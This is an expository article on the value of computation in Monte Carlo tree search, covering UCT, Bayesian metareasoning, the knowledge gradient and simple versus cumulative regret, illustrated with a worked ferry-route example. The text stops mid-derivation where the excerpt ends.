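# Value of computation: choosing which planning computations to run in tree search

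## Choosing an action by simulating its consequences

The value of computation, a quantity from decision theory and artificial intelligence, measures how much further computation should improve a decision maker's eventual choice. It matters most for planners, which are programs that choose an action by working out its possible consequences. Chess and Go programs are planners, as are many programs that steer robots. A planner almost never has time to work out every consequence, so it must choose which possible futures to examine and when to stop and act.

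### Sequential decision problems

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

Suppose a driver must catch a ferry, with a reward of 1 for catching it and 0 for missing it. From home, the driver can take the motorway or the hill road. The motorway flows freely with probability 0.8 and jams with probability 0.2, and after that the driver faces one more choice.

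| Road from home | Situation | Next choice | Chance of catching the ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Flowing (0.8) | Stay on | 0.9 |
| Motorway | Flowing (0.8) | Turn off | 0.6 |
| Motorway | Jammed (0.2) | Stay on | 0.1 |
| Motorway | Jammed (0.2) | Turn off | 0.4 |
| Hill road | Village (certain) | Bridge | 0.7 |
| Hill road | Village (certain) | Ford | 0.5 |

The true value of an action is the total reward to expect from taking it and then making the best choice at every later point. The Bellman equation expresses this as a recursion:

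$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $s'$ a possible next state, $P$ its probability and $R$ the reward for the transition. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less, and it can be 1 in a problem this short. The driver should stay on the motorway if traffic flows and turn off if it jams, so the motorway's true value is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. The hill road's true value is 0.70, so the driver should take the motorway.

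Six numbers are enough to solve the ferry problem, but the work multiplies with every extra choice. With $b$ actions per state and a horizon of $D$ steps, there are $b^D$ sequences of actions. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) includes a test problem in which a boat sails across a grid under shifting winds, with seven permitted directions at each point. Twenty moves give about 80 million billion sequences, before counting any change in the wind. Sampling helps somewhat, as Michael Kearns and colleagues had already shown that a tree of sampled futures can find a near-optimal action with a size that does not depend on the number of states. But the work needed for a single decision can still be overwhelming.

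Kocsis and Szepesvári pointed out how much work a planner could save by searching selectively. If it could safely ignore half the actions at every level of a tree of depth $D$, the work would shrink by a factor of $2^D$, or about a million at a depth of twenty. But it has to find out which half to ignore while it searches.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds its tree one simulated future at a time. The root represents the current state, the branches are actions, and the nodes below are states that those actions can lead to. As Baier notes in *Research Summary*, the method needs only a simulator that can produce sample outcomes, not an explicit list of all transition probabilities. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2022) divides each round into four steps: selection, expansion, simulation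 and backup.

Suppose the driver's route planner has run ten simulations. The driver caught the ferry in two of the four that began on the motorway and in four of the six that began on the hill road.

Selection comes first. Starting at the root, a rule known as the tree policy picks a branch, then another branch at the node below, and so on until it reaches a node with a branch that the tree does not yet contain. The standard tree policy is UCT (short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced. At each node it follows the action with the highest score

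$$\bar{x}_a + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{m_a}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_a$ is the average return of the simulations that took action $a$ from that node, $m_a$ is the number of those simulations, and $M$ is the number that took any action from the node. Programmers usually set the positive constant $c$ by trial and error. The second term is a bonus for rarely visited branches. It shrinks each time the planner takes action $a$ from the node and grows slowly while the planner takes other actions there.

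With $c = 1$ the motorway scores 0.50 + 1.07 = 1.57 and the hill road 0.67 + 0.88 = 1.54, so UCT selects the motorway even though its average is lower. With $c = 0.5$ the scores are 1.04 and 1.10, so UCT selects the hill road. Much of the planner's behaviour therefore depends on a constant with no obvious right value.

Take $c = 1$. The simulator draws a traffic condition, say a flowing motorway, and the search arrives at the first junction. Suppose the tree has a branch there for staying on but none for turning off. In the expansion step, the planner adds the missing branch. In the simulation step, often called a rollout, it plays out the rest of the journey from the new branch. In a longer problem, it would make the remaining choices by some quick rule, often at random. Some recent systems replace the rollout with an estimate from a trained neural network. Suppose the simulated driver catches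 the ferry, a return of 1.

Backup then carries this result up the path to the root. The new branch now has one success in one trial, and the motorway has three in five, an average of 0.60. The hill road's average stays at 0.67, but its bonus rises from 0.88 to 0.89 because there have now been eleven trials in total. The planner repeats the four steps until time runs out, and then the driver takes the root action with the highest average.

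These averages can be misleading early on. A driver who chose at random at every junction would catch the ferry with probability 0.65 by the motorway and 0.60 by the hill road, and the first simulations give averages close to those figures, below the true values of 0.80 and 0.70. The averages rise as UCT sends more simulations down the better branch at each junction. Dam and colleagues point out that backing up averages tends to underestimate a node's value, while backing up the maximum tends to overestimate it.

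Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that in finite-horizon problems, the probability that UCT chooses a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. In their tests on random game trees, the number of simulations UCT needed to find the right move grew roughly as $b^{D/2}$, about the same as for alpha-beta search, the classical method for two-player games. When they tolerated a small error rate, UCT could be faster.

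UCT takes its exploration bonus from UCB1, a rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler's winnings depend on the result of every pull, whereas a simulated trip uses the same amount of computation whether it ends well or badly.

### Uncertainty in a planner that knows the rules

A planner with a perfect simulator already knows how the world works, but it can still be uncertain about the value of an action. For example, the rules of chess determine the value of every opening move, but no player can tell those values just by reading the rules. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) calls this uncertainty "computational" rather than "epistemic", since it exists only because the planner has not done the necessary calculation.

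Probability can describe this kind of ignorance too. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) sets out the simplest case. Each simulation of an action either succeeds or fails (a Bernoulli variable), and it succeeds with a fixed frequency $\theta$ that the planner does not know. Before any simulation, the planner treats every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior).

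Suppose that $n$ simulations then give $s$ successes and $f$ failures. A frequency $\theta$ would produce that record with probability proportional to $\theta^s(1-\theta)^f$, so by Bayes' rule the planner's new distribution over $\theta$ has this same shape. It is the Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $f+1$, and its mean is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

This posterior mean is the planner's best estimate of the action's value and also the probability that the next simulation will succeed. After the eleven simulations of the ferry trip, the motorway has three successes and two failures, so its posterior mean is 4/7, or about 0.57. The hill road has four successes and two failures, so its posterior mean is 5/8, or about 0.63. Both are closer to one half than the raw averages because the uniform prior has more influence when there are few results.

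The distribution also shows how certain an estimate is. The raw average is the same for 3 successes in 5 and 60 in 100, but the standard deviation of the planner's distribution is about 0.17 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The distributions for all the actions together make up the planner's belief state. In this model, a belief state needs only two counts per action: (3, 2) for the motorway and (4, 2) for the hill road.

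Each new simulation result changes the planner's belief state, and the planner can calculate the probability of each possible change in advance. A further motorway simulation succeeds with probability 4/7 and raises the motorway's mean to 5/8; it fails with probability 3/7 and lowers the mean to 1/2. The probability-weighted average of these two means is 4/7, the same as the current mean. This holds for Bayesian updating in general, because a planner that expected its estimate to rise should already have raised it.

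In real tree search, unlike in the model, the frequency of success below a branch changes as the tree grows, because the improving tree policy makes better choices in later simulations. Sezener and Dayan acknowledge this drift but treat the returns as if they came from a fixed distribution, which keeps the mathematics manageable. One result can also be informative about more than one action, as when two routes share a bridge. A belief state can represent this too, but not with separate counts for each action.

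### Choosing what to think about

The driver's planner has two decisions to make. The first is whether to take the motorway or the hill road. Hay and colleagues call this the object-level decision, and it changes the world. The second is whether to simulate the motorway again, simulate the hill road again, or stop and set off. This is the metalevel decision, and making it is called metareasoning. Another simulation takes time and changes only the belief state, so the car stays where it is.

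Older game programs hardly treated the choice of which computations to run as a decision. They explored moves in a fixed order to a fixed depth and pruned lines that could not affect the result. Hay and colleagues argue that this wastes effort on unpromising or highly predictable lines that would be better spent on lines whose outcome helps to pick the move. This metalevel decision can be modeled as a sequential decision problem in which the states are belief states and the actions are computations, plus one action that ends deliberation. Metareasoning values a computation by how much it should improve the action finally chosen, minus a penalty for running it.

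### From information value to UCT

This way of valuing computation is older than the programs that use it. In 1966 Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, published "Information Value Theory", and in 1968 James Matheson, at the Stanford Research Institute, extended the idea to calculation. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted both papers in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

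Howard imagined a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2, with all values equally likely. Its best bid was 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then asked what the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal either number in advance. Learning its own cost would raise the expected profit to only 28/96, whereas learning the lowest rival bid would raise it to 54/96. The rival bid is twice as uncertain as the cost but 27 times as valuable to know, because the company can use it to decide whether to win the contract, and at what price. The value of information therefore depends on what the decision maker can do with it as well as on how much uncertainty it removes.

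Matheson replaced the clairvoyant with analysis that the company could buy. With no further analysis, the expected profit was $281,250. The company could run a Monte Carlo study of its costs for $400 in setup plus $350 per sample. After paying for the study, the expected profit was $281,980 with two samples, $282,070 with three and $282,030 with four, so the company should buy three. A complete analysis for $3,000 would lead to a better bid than any of these studies, but the expected profit after paying for it would be lower, at $281,722.

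In the same year, the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea to control search in chess. He later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that optimally choose what to think about before they act.

Artificial intelligence researchers took up the idea in the 1980s. Eric Horvitz, working on medical decision systems at Stanford, wanted programs that could determine when a rough answer now was better than an exact one later. His 1987 paper *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* defined the net value of computation as the gain in the value of the decision minus the loss from the extra computing, such as the harm done when a physician waits. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, by Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, later applied an "expected value of computation" to a high-stakes medical problem. In work published between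 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated the metalevel decision as a sequential problem with an explicit model of what each computation might return, and used this approach to guide game-tree search in Othello.

UCT grew out of bandit theory in 2006, separately from metareasoning, and became the core of MoGo, a successful Go program. In 2012, Hay and colleagues described metareasoning and UCT as two independent threads of research on the same problem.

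## What the value of a computation is

A planner that stops thinking takes the action with the highest posterior mean, so that mean is the value it expects from acting now. One more computation will shift some of the means, and the planner will then take whichever action comes out highest. The value of the computation is the expected highest mean afterwards minus the highest mean now. Write $\mu_a$ for the current posterior mean of action $a$ and $\mu'_a$ for its posterior mean once the result is in. Then

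$$\mathrm{VOC} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \mu'_a\right] - \max_a \mu_a$$

The expectation is over every possible result of the computation, weighted by its probability under the planner's current belief state. Many papers on tree search call the value of a computation the value of information, since a simulation result is an observation.

The net value subtracts the computation's cost, which must be on the same scale as the action values. In the ferry problem, a cost of 0.01 per simulation means that the time one simulation takes is as bad as a one-percentage-point drop in the chance of catching the ferry. The definition assumes that the planner acts immediately after the computation, so it undervalues computations that are useful only in combination with others.

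### One simulation, worked through

Suppose the planner knows that action A is worth 0.6 and has a uniform prior over action B's success rate, so B's mean is 0.5. Hay and colleagues use the same setup, one known option and one uncertain option, as a small case of the general problem. A planner that stops now takes A and expects 0.6. If it simulates B once, the rule $(s+1)/(n+2)$ from the previous section gives two possible belief states.

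| Result of simulating B | Probability | Mean of A | Mean of B | Action taken | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.667 | B | 0.667 |
| Failure | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.333 | A | 0.600 |

The last column averages 0.633, so the simulation is worth 0.5 × (0.667 − 0.6) = 0.033. If the penalty for running a simulation is 0.01, the simulation's net value is 0.023 and the planner should run it. If the penalty is 0.05, the net value is −0.017 and the planner should take A without simulating.

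The figure of 0.033 is an average over the possible values of B's true success frequency $\theta$, and for many of them the simulation makes the planner's choice worse on average. The simulation succeeds with probability $\theta$, and the planner then switches from an action worth 0.6 to one worth $\theta$, so the expected change in the true value of its choice is $\theta(\theta - 0.6)$. This is negative whenever B is the worse action. At $\theta = 0.3$ it is −0.09, because a lucky success would mislead the planner into choosing B. At $\theta = 0.9$ it is +0.27. The average over all frequencies from 0 to 1 is 1/3 − 0.3 = 0.033.

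### Comparing the new choice with the old one

Many authors write the value in another way. Let $\alpha$ be the action that is best now. For each possible result, take the action that is best under the new beliefs and subtract the value of $\alpha$ under those same new beliefs:

$$\mathrm{VOC} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \mu'_a - \mu'_\alpha\right]$$

The two forms agree because the average of a planner's possible future estimates equals its present estimate, as in the motorway example (the law of total expectation). So $\mathbb{E}[\mu'_\alpha] = \mu_\alpha$, and $\mu_\alpha$ is by definition the current maximum. Substituting the current maximum for $\mathbb{E}[\mu'_\alpha]$ turns the second form into the first. This holds for posterior means of the root actions, but the two forms can disagree when a planner compares other kinds of estimate further down the tree.

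In the example above, the forms agree for every result because A's mean never changes. They differ for individual results when the planner simulates the action that is currently best. For example, if A's known value were 0.4, B would currently be the best action, with a mean of 0.5.

| Result of simulating B | New mean of B | Best action afterwards | New maximum minus old maximum | New maximum minus B's new mean |
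|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.667 | B | +0.167 | 0 |
| Failure | 0.333 | A | −0.100 | +0.067 |
| Average | 0.500 | | 0.033 | 0.033 |

The first form counts a success as a gain and a failure as a loss. In the second form, a success has no value because the planner would have taken B anyway, and all the value comes from a failure, which lets the planner avoid a bad choice. Simulating the action that already looks best can therefore be worthwhile, since a planner that simulated only the other actions would never discover that it had overestimated that one.

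### Never negative before cost, and sometimes zero

The action $\alpha$ that looked best before a computation is still available afterwards, so the new maximum is at least $\mu'_\alpha$ whatever the result. The second form therefore averages numbers that are never negative, and the value cannot be negative until the planner subtracts the cost. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2027) proves the same thing in terms of loss. A planner can always ignore a result and act as it would have done, which leaves its expected loss unchanged, so choosing again using the result cannot raise that loss.

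Sezener and Dayan raise an apparent paradox: computing can be worthwhile even though no estimate changes on average. This is possible because the highest estimate is the one that matters to the planner, and the highest of several fluctuating numbers rises on average even when each number's own average stays level (a case of Jensen's inequality). In the first example, A's mean stays at 0.6 and B's averages 0.5, yet the expected maximum rises from 0.6 to 0.633.

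A computation has zero value when the current favourite would still be best, or tied for best, after every possible result. If A's known value is 0.7 instead, a single success raises B's estimated value only to 0.667, so the planner chooses A either way. The simulation then has no value, although B may still be the better action and the planner is as uncertain about B as it was before A's value changed. One simulation of B has its highest value, 0.083, when A is worth 0.5, and this falls steadily on either side to zero at 1/3 and 2/3.

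Horvitz and colleagues studied a medical problem with the same structure. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care shows signs of breathing difficulty, and a program must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and goes untreated, she may suffer a cardiac arrest. If she is not, a ventilator may lead to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The expected value of each choice is linear in the probability of respiratory failure, and the two values are equal at one threshold probability. Further inference can refine the program's estimate of her probability of respiratory failure, but it improves the decision only if it can move the estimate across the threshold.

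### Normal beliefs and the knowledge gradient

Many simulations return a score rather than a success or a failure. A common model represents the planner's belief about each action's true value as a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and treats each simulation result as the true value plus normal noise with standard deviation $s$. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) describes this model for ranking and selection, the branch of statistics and operations research that studies how to pick the best of several options from noisy measurements.

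The value of one simulation follows in three steps.

1. Bayes' rule moves the action's mean towards the result by a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+s^2)$ of the distance between them.
2. Before the simulation runs, the planner expects the result to fall around the current mean with standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}$. The new mean is therefore also normal around the current one, with standard deviation

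$$t = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}$$

3. Let $d$ be the gap between the simulated action and its relevant rival. For an action that trails, the rival is the current favourite. For the favourite itself, it is the runner-up. The choice changes only if the mean moves by more than $d$ towards the rival's, and the planner then gains the excess. With $p$ as the density of the shift, the value is $\int_d^\infty (x-d)\,p(x)\,dx$.

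Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, uses the same kind of integral for a rival move in a game, with a different density. For the normal density the integral has a closed form. With $z = d/t$,

$$\mathrm{VOC} = t\left[\phi(z) - z\,(1-\Phi(z))\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, the probability of a draw below a given point.

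Here $t$ is the typical size of the shift that one simulation can cause, and $z$ is the gap between the two actions' estimated values divided by $t$. The bracket is about 0.40 when the two actions have equal estimated values and shrinks very fast as $z$ grows, because it combines the chance of closing the gap with the average overshoot.

| Gap $d$ | Belief s.d. $\sigma$ | Noise s.d. $s$ | Typical shift $t$ | Value of one simulation |
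|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.001 |

Widening the gap from 0.5 to 2 cuts the value about two hundredfold. Removing all the noise only doubles it, because when the planner is this uncertain, even one noisy simulation shifts the mean considerably. Halving the planner's uncertainty $\sigma$ cuts the value a hundredfold, because a more certain planner expects the result to be close to its estimate and also gives the result less weight.

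In ranking and selection, this quantity is called the knowledge gradient, where "gradient" refers to the gain in knowledge from the next sample. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) credits Frazier and colleagues (2008) with the knowledge-gradient procedure, which always takes the measurement with the highest knowledge gradient. Sezener and Dayan note that knowledge gradients are equivalent to computation values in problems with no tree, and Tuisov derives this equivalence from the definition of regret, which is how much worse the chosen action is than the best one.

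*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) writes the bracket as $f(\zeta) = \zeta\Phi(\zeta) + \phi(\zeta)$, which is the same expression with $\zeta = -z$. It illustrates the trade-off between mean and uncertainty with sets of five options, including one set whose options differ in both but are all equally worth measuring. By this formula, with noise of 1, simulating an action that trails by 1 and has a belief s.d. of 1.33 is about as valuable as simulating one that trails by 0.5 and has a belief s.d. of 1.

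A normal distribution has no upper limit, so under this model every uncertain action has some chance of overtaking the current best, and simulating it has a value above zero, however small. In the success-or-failure example with A at 0.7, the value is zero because no single result is large enough to change the choice. Having values above zero helps explain a guarantee that *Review on Ranking and Selection* gives for the knowledge-gradient procedure, which is that the option it selects converges to the true best as the sampling budget grows without limit. The guarantee applies to a planner that uses its whole budget. If each simulation carries even a small penalty, a value of 0.0005 is usually too low to justify running one.

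The closed form also assumes that simulating one action gives no information about the others, which is false for routes that share a bridge. The general definition still covers that case, and *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* includes a normal model with correlated beliefs, in which each measurement has a stronger effect. The simple formula no longer applies, because one simulation can change both of the estimates that define the gap. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* presents the independent model mainly for insight and describes it as unlikely to have much practical use in real laboratory problems.

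### Russell and Wefald's formulation

The definition so far takes for granted that a planner has posterior means and compares them. Russell and Wefald began from something more general, the idea that a computation is an action. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, set out the version that the pair published in 1991. At every moment the agent has a default external action $\alpha$, the best it has found so far, and a set of possible computations $S_1, \dots, S_k$. Decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility, whether it is external or internal. A computation's only effect outside the agent is delay, so its utility has to come from the external action that it leads to. Its net value is

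$$V(S_j) = U([S_j]) - U([\alpha])$$

where $[X]$ stands for the state of the world after $X$ and $U$ for its utility.

For a complete computation, which ends with the agent committing to an action, the first term is the utility of taking that action after the delay. Schut and Wooldridge give the example of a chief executive who plans an unpopular measure, such as closing factories, and could first spend a week running a simulation model. The value of running the model is the utility of acting on its results in a week minus the utility of going ahead with the current plan today.

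A partial computation leaves the agent free to go on thinking. Its utility is an average over every sequence of further computations $T$ that the agent might run, each weighted by the probability that the agent will run it:

$$U([S_j]) = \sum_T P(T)\, U([\alpha_T, [S_j, T]])$$

Here $\alpha_T$ is the action the agent takes at the end of the sequence. The value of a first step therefore depends on how the agent would choose all its later steps, and there can be very many sequences. Russell and Wefald made the problem manageable by valuing every computation as if it were complete, which they called the single-step assumption. This leads to the simple definition at the start of the section. The assumption was a deliberate approximation, and *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) had already shown that it fails in general.

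Separating benefit from cost requires one more assumption, that the loss from delay depends only on how long the computation takes. Net value is then the improvement in the action minus a time cost $TC(|S_j|)$, where $|S_j|$ is the duration. The assumption is reasonable for a board game with a clock but fails for Horvitz's patient. Delay harms her if she is in respiratory failure, and Horvitz and colleagues assume that it does no harm otherwise, so the loss from delay depends on the same unknown that the program is reasoning about. The threshold for treating her also shifts as time passes. In such a problem the planner has to value each action at the time it would be taken, rather than subtract one fixed time cost at the end.

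Under the resulting control rule, the agent keeps running the computation with the highest expected net value until no computation has a positive expected net value, and then takes $\alpha$.

A real agent does not know the utilities, so Russell and Wefald replaced them with estimates based on the evidence so far. Let $u$ be the list of new estimates that a computation might produce for all the external actions, $p_j(u)$ their joint probability density, and $p_{\alpha j}$ the density for the new estimate of $\alpha$ alone. The expected benefit of the computation, before the time cost, is then

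$$\int \max(u)\, p_j(u)\, du - \int u\, p_{\alpha j}(u)\, du$$

The first integral is the expected value of the new best action, and the second is the expected new value of the old best action, so this expression is the second form of the definition.

### Where the probabilities come from

The densities in that expression describe results that the planner has not yet computed, so it needs a probability model of those results. Its choices will be only as good as the model. Tuisov lists this dependence as a limitation of the whole approach and warns that a wrong model can lead the planner to rank computations in the wrong order.

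A wrong model can also make a computation harmful on average. Return to the first example, with A worth 0.6, and suppose that actions like B in fact have frequencies spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. The planner still assumes the range 0 to 1 and calculates a value of +0.033, but the computation's actual expected gain is the average of $\theta(\theta-0.6)$ over the range 0 to 0.6, which is −0.06. The proof that the value is never negative holds only for averages under the planner's own beliefs, so it doesn't rule out this loss.

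One reply is that the model can come from experience. Schut and Wooldridge explain that an agent can gather statistics on its past computations and use them as the distributions for future ones. Horvitz and colleagues likewise expect a program to learn and refine its knowledge of how its beliefs change with more inference. Russell's Othello program, for example, treats the values of a position's successors as random draws from a distribution. Russell inferred the mean and spread of that distribution from recorded Othello statistics on how the best successor's value compares with the value of the position itself. A single set of statistics then serves for a very large number of positions. But the planner needs a record for every new domain, and positions that share the same statistics may differ in ways that matter.

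Another reply is to choose a prior that makes the calculation easy. A conjugate prior keeps the same form when updated, as the Beta distribution does in the ferry problem and the normal distribution does for noisy scores, so the planner needs to store only a few numbers per action. The choice of prior still matters a great deal, especially early in the search. Suppose the planner's prior for B is the uniform prior updated on four successes and four failures. B's mean is still 0.5, but one more success would raise it only to 6/11, or 0.545. That is below A's 0.6, so the value of simulating B once falls from 0.033 to zero.

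Hay and colleagues point out that in many applications, including Go, no prior distributions are available, and they offer bounds that hold for any distribution of results between 0 and 1. Suppose the favourite has an average return of $\bar{x}_\alpha$ and a rival has an average of $\bar{x}_i$ over $m_i$ simulations. The value of running $N$ more simulations of the rival is at most

$$\frac{N(1-\bar{x}_\alpha)}{m_i} \times P(\text{the rival's average catches up})$$

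The fraction is an upper bound on how far the rival's average could rise above the favourite's if every new simulation returned 1. The probability is at most $2\exp(-1.37\,(\bar{x}_\alpha-\bar{x}_i)^2 m_i)$ by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average of bounded samples is to stray far from its expected value. A matching bound covers further simulations of the favourite, whose average might fall below the runner-up's.

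This generality makes the bounds loose. Suppose the favourite's average is 0.6 and a rival's is 0.5 after 100 simulations. The bound on the value of 100 more simulations of the rival is 0.20. For a planner that began with a uniform prior and treated the favourite's 0.6 as exact, removing all uncertainty about that rival would be worth only about 0.0004. The bound can still help to rank candidates, since for a rival with an average of 0.4 it is 0.003, about sixty times lower. But it is too far from the true value to compare with a known cost, and Hay and colleagues chose their stopping threshold by a calibration experiment. The bounds also still assume that results are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but the distribution drifts as a search tree grows.

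## Simple regret, cumulative regret and information gain

A planner can also judge a search by its regret, which is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken. The value of a computation is the amount by which the planner should expect it to reduce simple regret, the regret of the action chosen when the search ends.

### Three kinds of regret

Write $\theta_a$ for the true value of action $a$. If the planner finally takes action $J$, its simple regret is

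$$r = \max_a \theta_a - \theta_J$$

In the ferry problem the motorway is worth 0.80 and the hill road 0.70, so a planner that sends the driver over the hill has a simple regret of 0.10. A planner that chooses the motorway has a simple regret of zero, no matter how many simulations it ran on the hill road.

Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall of every trial made along the way. If trial $t$ used action $I_t$, the total after $n$ trials is

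$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\max_a \theta_a - \theta_{I_t}\right)$$

Six of the eleven simulated ferry trips began on the hill road, so that search has a cumulative regret of 6 × 0.10 = 0.60, whichever road the driver then takes.

In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, cumulative regret matters because every patient lives with the result of the treatment received. A company that tests several formulas for a skin cream cares only about the one it ends up selling, so simple regret is the relevant measure. Both examples come from Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*. Computer Go led them to simple regret, since a Go program spends a fixed amount of processor time and then plays one move. They preferred simple regret to counting right and wrong choices because it treats a choice that is almost as good as the best one as a small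 loss.

A planner cannot calculate either quantity, since both depend on the true values. It can, however, average its simple regret over its current belief state:

$$\mathrm{BSR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \theta_a\right] - \max_a \mu_a$$

This is the Bayesian simple regret. The first term is the expected value of the truly best action, whichever that is, and the second is the highest posterior mean. The difference is also the value of perfect information, the expected gain from learning every true value before choosing.

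### Why value equals the expected fall in regret

The link to the value of a computation takes four steps.

1. Let $M = \max_a \theta_a$ be the value of the truly best action. The regret now is $\mathbb{E}[M] - \max_a \mu_a$.
2. A computation returns a result $o$. The planner updates its beliefs, and its regret becomes $\mathbb{E}[M \mid o] - \max_a \mu'_a$.
3. Before running the computation, the planner can average this over the possible results. Its average future estimate of $M$ equals its present estimate, so the expected regret afterwards is $\mathbb{E}[M] - \mathbb{E}[\max_a \mu'_a]$.
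4. Subtracting the expected regret afterwards from the regret now cancels $\mathbb{E}[M]$ and leaves

$$\mathrm{BSR} - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{BSR}'] = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \mu'_a\right] - \max_a \mu_a$$

The right-hand side is the value of the computation before subtracting its cost. Sezener and Dayan conclude that a planner that always runs the computation with the highest value gets the largest expected reduction in Bayesian simple regret from its next step, which they call one-step optimality. The argument makes no assumption about the form of the belief distributions, so it also covers actions whose values are correlated. The planner can also rank computations without calculating the expected maximum of many uncertain quantities, which is hard to compute.

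The example with action A known to be worth 0.6 and a uniform prior over B's success rate shows the cancellation.

| Belief state | Expected value of the truly best action | Highest posterior mean | Bayesian simple regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before simulating B | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0.080 |
| After a success | 0.739 | 0.667 | 0.072 |
| After a failure | 0.621 | 0.600 | 0.021 |
| Average of the two results | 0.680 | 0.633 | 0.047 |

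The first entry is 0.6 × 0.6 for the cases where A is better, plus 0.32 for the cases where B is better. The simulation leaves the average of the second column unchanged and raises the average of the third by 0.033, so the regret falls by 0.033 on average. The previous section calculated the same value directly.

A single result can still raise the regret. If A is worth 0.7, the regret before the simulation is 0.045. A failure lowers it to 0.009, but a success raises it to 0.081, because B is now more likely to be better than A and the planner still prefers A. The average is still 0.045, which agrees with the earlier finding that this simulation has no value.

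Like the value itself, the identity applies only to the next computation and holds only under the planner's own beliefs. In a deeper tree, the planner makes further choices after the first action, so a definition of regret must also specify what the planner will know when it makes them.

### What UCB1 minimises

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced UCB1, a rule for choosing among slot machines that is the basis of UCT's exploration bonus. They measured success by expected cumulative regret over all plays. Lai and Robbins had already shown that this regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays. Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1's regret stays within a logarithmic bound after any number of plays, for any payouts between 0 and 1.

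It does so by limiting the plays of inferior machines. If a machine's mean payout trails the best by $\Delta$, UCB1 plays it on average at most

$$\frac{8\ln n}{\Delta^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}$$

times in $n$ plays. One of their test problems has two machines that pay out with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. For that gap, the limit is about 820 plays out of ten thousand and about 1,230 out of a million. Almost all the extra plays go to the better machine.

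Minimizing cumulative regret suits a gambler but not a planner, because simulating a poor action takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues conclude that bandit rules are wrongly biased away from actions whose current estimates are low, and that they have no criterion for stopping, because their designers had endless sequences of plays in mind. Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, add that exploitation is meaningless in search, because a planner gains nothing by sampling the best action again once it has found it.

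Low cumulative regret somewhat improves the final choice. If a planner picks its final action at random, giving each action a probability equal to its share of the $n$ simulations, its expected simple regret equals its expected cumulative regret divided by $n$. With UCB1 this falls at least as fast as a constant times $\ln n / n$, so the final choice improves with more simulations. The dispute is about how much faster simple regret could fall.

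### Exponential and polynomial rates

Uniform sampling simulates every action equally often, and the planner then takes the one with the highest average. For $K$ actions with returns between 0 and 1, Bubeck and colleagues proved that the expected simple regret is at most

$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0} \Delta_a\, e^{-\Delta_a^2 \lfloor n/K \rfloor}$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the gap between action $a$ and the best action. The reasoning is short. The planner takes a worse action only if that action's average has caught up with the best one's, and Hoeffding's inequality makes this exponentially unlikely as the samples accumulate. With two actions and a gap of 0.1, the bound is 0.00067 after 1,000 simulations and 0.0000045 after 2,000.

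No strategy with low cumulative regret can match this rate. Suppose that a strategy keeps its expected cumulative regret within a constant multiple of some function $\varepsilon(n)$ on every problem with success-or-failure results. Take any three or more success rates that are all different and all below 1. Then for at least one way of assigning those rates to the actions,

$$\mathbb{E}[r_n] \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\varepsilon(n)}$$

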